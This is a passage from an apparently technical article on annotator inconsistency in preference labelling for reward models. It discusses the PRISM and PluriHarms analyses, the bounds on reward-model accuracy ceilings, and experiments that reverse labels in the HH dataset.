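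The new repeats should include some clear pairs, because a careful annotator will flip mostly on close pairs, while someone who guesses will flip on clear ones too. In the kidney experiments, flip rates on easy pairs were 1% or 2%, so an annotator who flips on five of 20 clear pairs is probably not reading them.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a team should find out what kind of answer it has before deciding how to use it. They distinguish four kinds:

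| Kind of answer | Typical sign | Suggested response | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Different answers to the same item | Exclude or down-weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference: she forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers when the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
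| Measurement artifact: she misreads the item or the task | Illogical answers, or groups that read a criterion differently | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference: she holds a real view, which may still be unsettled | Stable answers across time and wording | Use for training | 1 |

The last column comes from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses during conversations. The researchers found 44 cases where someone saw the same model give the same response to the same prompt but gave it scores at least 15 points apart. The average change was 35 points. They classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference because the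 answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The 57% is a share of these large changes, not an estimate of how many PRISM ratings lack a preference behind them. The sample included only answers that had moved by at least 15 points, which excludes most stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

It is also unclear how common large changes are. The main text reports them in 136 of roughly 680 pairs of similar items (20%), while an appendix that uses a wider pool reports them in 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The items in each pair only had to be similar, so neither figure is a flip rate for exact repeats.

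Some changes of this size would occur by chance. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, changes of 15 points or more would average about 22 points. The observed average is higher, so modest random error can't fully explain it. The explanation could be that some people make larger errors, or that the same reply is more useful at one point in a conversation than at another.

The researchers classified cases mainly by their own reading of the content, calling a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible reason for the annotator to have a preference. All 18 cases on generic content, such as greetings, fell into this category. The researchers take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it follows almost directly from their rule. They didn't ask the annotators, and someone may be sure that a greeting is fine without knowing whether "fine" means a score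 of 50 or 100.

The cases also undermine the paper's decision procedure, which treats low test-retest reliability as the sign of a non-attitude and recommends filtering or down-weighting. In each of the 44 cases, the same item received different answers, yet the researchers put 19 of the cases in categories other than non-attitudes. A repeat round can therefore identify unstable answers, but not which of them are non-attitudes.

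### What excluding inconsistent annotators changed

Ghafouri and colleagues returned to the 0-to-100 harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) to see how exclusion affects the labels. In that dataset, all 100 annotators rated all 150 requests. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests and treat disagreement about them as information about people's values. Other projects often remove such disagreement by averaging the ratings.

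Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgement about harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings had been drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all requests. Because this measure doesn't involve repeated ratings of the same request, the result is not strong evidence that test-retest inconsistency distorts safety labels.

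However, a high ratio can reflect careful judgment rather than inconsistency, because the requests within a theme are not equally harmful. Li and colleagues designed the dataset to run from benign to clearly harmful, so an annotator who separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will have a high ratio, while one who rates every privacy request 80 will have a ratio of zero.

The ratio also depends on how strict the annotator is. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated requests about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, but annotators who rate near the top of the scale also have less room to vary.

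Dividing by each person's own variance doesn't fully remove this problem. Suppose a lenient annotator gives 11 requests the scores 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and a strict annotator scores each request 30 points higher, capped at 100. For a theme made up of the five most harmful requests, the lenient annotator's scores run from 60 to 100, and her ratio is 0.23. The strict annotator gives 90 once and 100 four times, for a ratio of 0.03. The strict annotator looks far more consistent, although each applies a fixed standard. On a theme of mild requests the effect reverses, so its overall size depends on the mix of themes.

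The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconstruct. The appendix describes repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, with ratings above 50 counting as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Adding the two counts gives 28 requests, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but that sum would combine the effects of excluding two opposite groups.

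Removing half the annotators at random would also change some majority labels, especially in a dataset with many borderline requests. If 52 of 100 people call a request harmful, a random half of them will have a majority for "not harmful" more than a quarter of the time. A team considering exclusion should use its own data to compare its rule with random removal of the same number of annotators, repeated several hundred times. If the rule changes no more labels than random removal does, the team has little evidence that inconsistency was distorting the majority labels. If it changes more, the team still has to find out whether the new labels are better or just stricter.

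Other results in the same paper are reasons not to exclude annotators. The ratios vary continuously, with no natural cutoff between good and bad annotators. Age, education, politics and the other recorded traits predict almost none of the variation, so a team can't use them to screen annotators when hiring. In the model that includes these traits, differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the remaining variance in the ratio, compared with about 51% for differences between themes. Although the ratio is an imperfect measure, this suggests examining the items before the annotators.

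Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model, how common invalid answers are, and where the thresholds should be. Until researchers answer these questions, exclusion is easiest to justify when an annotator shows several signs of unreliability, such as failed attention tests, changed answers on clear pairs and implausibly fast answers. Excluding anyone else risks removing people with unusual or undecided views and mistaking the resulting agreement for better data.

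### How accurate a reward model can be

Self-agreement also limits how well any reward model can predict an annotator's labels. If she gives her usual answer to a pair with probability $p$, the best possible prediction is that answer, which is right with probability $p$. The accuracy ceiling is the average of $p$ over all pairs. A repeat round instead measures the average of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is enough to calculate a range for the ceiling.

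The lower limit follows from rewriting self-agreement on a single pair:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = p - (2p-1)(1-p)$$

The usual answer has a probability of at least one half, so the product on the right is never negative. Self-agreement on a pair is therefore never higher than $p$. The ceiling is at least as high as self-agreement, and the two are equal for someone like Tom.

For the upper limit, let $x = 2p-1$, which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty. Self-agreement on a pair is then $(1+x^2)/2$, so the average of $x^2$ is $2s-1$. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so the average of $x$ is at most $\sqrt{2s-1}$. Since $p$ is $(1+x)/2$,

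$$s \;\le\; \text{accuracy ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

An annotator reaches the upper limit if every pair is equally hard for her, like Nadia.

| Self-agreement | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% |
| 68% | 68–80% |
| 75% | 75–85% |
| 82% | 82–90% |
| 90% | 90–95% |

If an annotator agrees with herself on 68% of repeated pairs, a reward model that predicts 72% of her labels may already be as accurate as possible, or it may be 8 points short. Accuracy above her self-agreement is not suspicious in itself. But 85% on a large test set would be, because no model can exceed 80% by predicting her preferences. The test pairs might have leaked into the training data, or they might be easier than the repeated pairs.

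Taken at face value, the 73.9% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* puts the ceiling on accuracy between 74% and 85%. The model scored 72.8%, so it could have 1 to 12 points left to gain. That ceiling is an average over easy and hard pairs, and the model was 88.8% accurate on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. A team can learn more by calculating self-agreement separately for pairs on which its model is confident and pairs on which it isn't.

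A reward model that gives everyone the same scores has a lower maximum accuracy, because it can't predict lasting differences between people. The same formula applies, with between-annotator agreement in place of self-agreement. For the offensive language task in *Consistency is Key*, self-agreement was 74.4% and between-annotator agreement was 68.3%. The maximum accuracy is therefore 74% to 85% for a model that takes the annotator's identity as input, and 68% to 80% for one that gives the same answer for everyone.

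These ceilings apply to single labels and are higher when the test labels are majority votes. The best model would match 80% of Nadia's single answers but 90% of the majority votes of three of her answers. A team can therefore collect several labels for each test pair to tell a weak model from noisy labels. If the team mainly wants to know whether the model is good enough, the extra labels are more useful in the test set than in the training set.

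The formula also assumes that annotators don't remember their first answers and that their standards don't drift. Memory makes the ceiling look too high, while drift can make it look too low for labels collected in a single round. A model can reach the ceiling and still be bad, since it may only have learned the annotators' biases.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu tested how much label errors matter by reversing some of the labels in HH, a dataset with 160,800 training pairs, and training reward models on the altered data. Wu used two language models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and repeated each condition three or five times with different random seeds. The test labels stayed unchanged.

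Accuracy was a poor indicator of the damage from reversed labels. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and with 30% reversed it was above 61%. The reward margin, which is the average amount by which the response that annotators chose outscored the one they rejected, fell much faster. It halved with 16% of labels reversed for DeBERTa and with 33% reversed for Gemma.

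The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this. Suppose annotators choose A on some pair 95% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94. If 16% of labels are reversed at random, A wins only about 81% of the time in the data, and the fitted margin falls to 1.42, slightly less than half. The model still ranks the pair correctly because A still wins most of the time, so random reversals reduce the model's confidence long before they change its choices. Gemma kept more of its margin than this calculation suggests, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

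A model with smaller margins is therefore not necessarily worse, since noisier labels justify less confidence. But Wu also found that the model's choices changed. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa picked a different winner from the model trained on uncorrupted labels on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% reversed, it did so on 20%. Many of these changes don't show up in accuracy because some correct mistakes and others introduce them. Part of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between response length and reward also rose as label errors increased, from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed.

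Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with the uncorrupted model. The benefit shrank as the label error rate rose, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew. A team that looks only at its reward model's scores could therefore believe its chatbot is improving when it isn't. The uncorrupted model's scores are imperfect too, because it was trained on the same dataset and may share its biases.

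Reversing labels did the most damage when the pairs were close. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa disagreed with the uncorrupted model about the winner on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins led to disagreement on only 23%. This seems alarming because people also change their answers most often on close pairs.

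Real flips on close pairs are much less harmful than Wu's reversals. An annotator who finds two responses equally good will choose each about half the time, so her errors largely cancel across many such pairs. Wu reversed all the closest pairs, which trained the model on the opposite of what annotators preferred. This resembles a systematic bias more than inconsistency. Reversals spread evenly across all pairs are also unlike real flips, because they affect clear pairs as often as close ones, and people rarely flip on clear pairs.

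A flip rate also isn't the percentage of labels that are reversed. By the ceiling formula, if an annotator's flip rate is 32%, between 20% and 32% of their labels differ from the best possible prediction. HH already contained its annotators' own inconsistency before Wu reversed any labels. If 20% of its labels were already unusual answers, reversing another 16% at random would bring the total to about 30%. These results therefore don't establish 16% or 33% as a safe limit for the flip rate.

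Wu points out that errors which depend on wording or context are harder to correct than random noise. More data will compensate for annotators who flip their choices at random, but if they all lean towards longer responses when tired, more data from tired annotators will only strengthen the reward model's bias towards length.

### Choosing a response

| Result | What to do first | What to avoid |
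|---|---|---|
| Flips cluster on one kind of prompt | Ask annotators how they read the task, then rewrite the instructions and test both versions | Excluding the annotators who happened to get those prompts |
| Flips are mostly on close pairs | Allow ties, collect more labels and train on the shares | Discarding every close pair |
| Flips mostly go in one direction | Find out when and why the standard changed, then relabel a sample | Treating the changes as random noise |
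| An annotator matches on half of ten repeats | Collect 30 more repeats, including clear pairs, and check attention tests | Excluding her on ten repeats |
| An annotator is consistent but often wrong on expert-labelled pairs | Correct the misunderstanding and review her earlier labels | Giving her more weight for consistency |
| Excluding inconsistent annotators changes many majority labels | Compare with random exclusions and check whether the remaining group is stricter | Assuming that the new labels are better |
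| The reward model's accuracy is within the ceiling range | Collect several labels for each test pair | Concluding that the model can't improve |
| The reward model's accuracy is above the ceiling range | Check for leaked test pairs and an easier test set | Reporting it as better than human |
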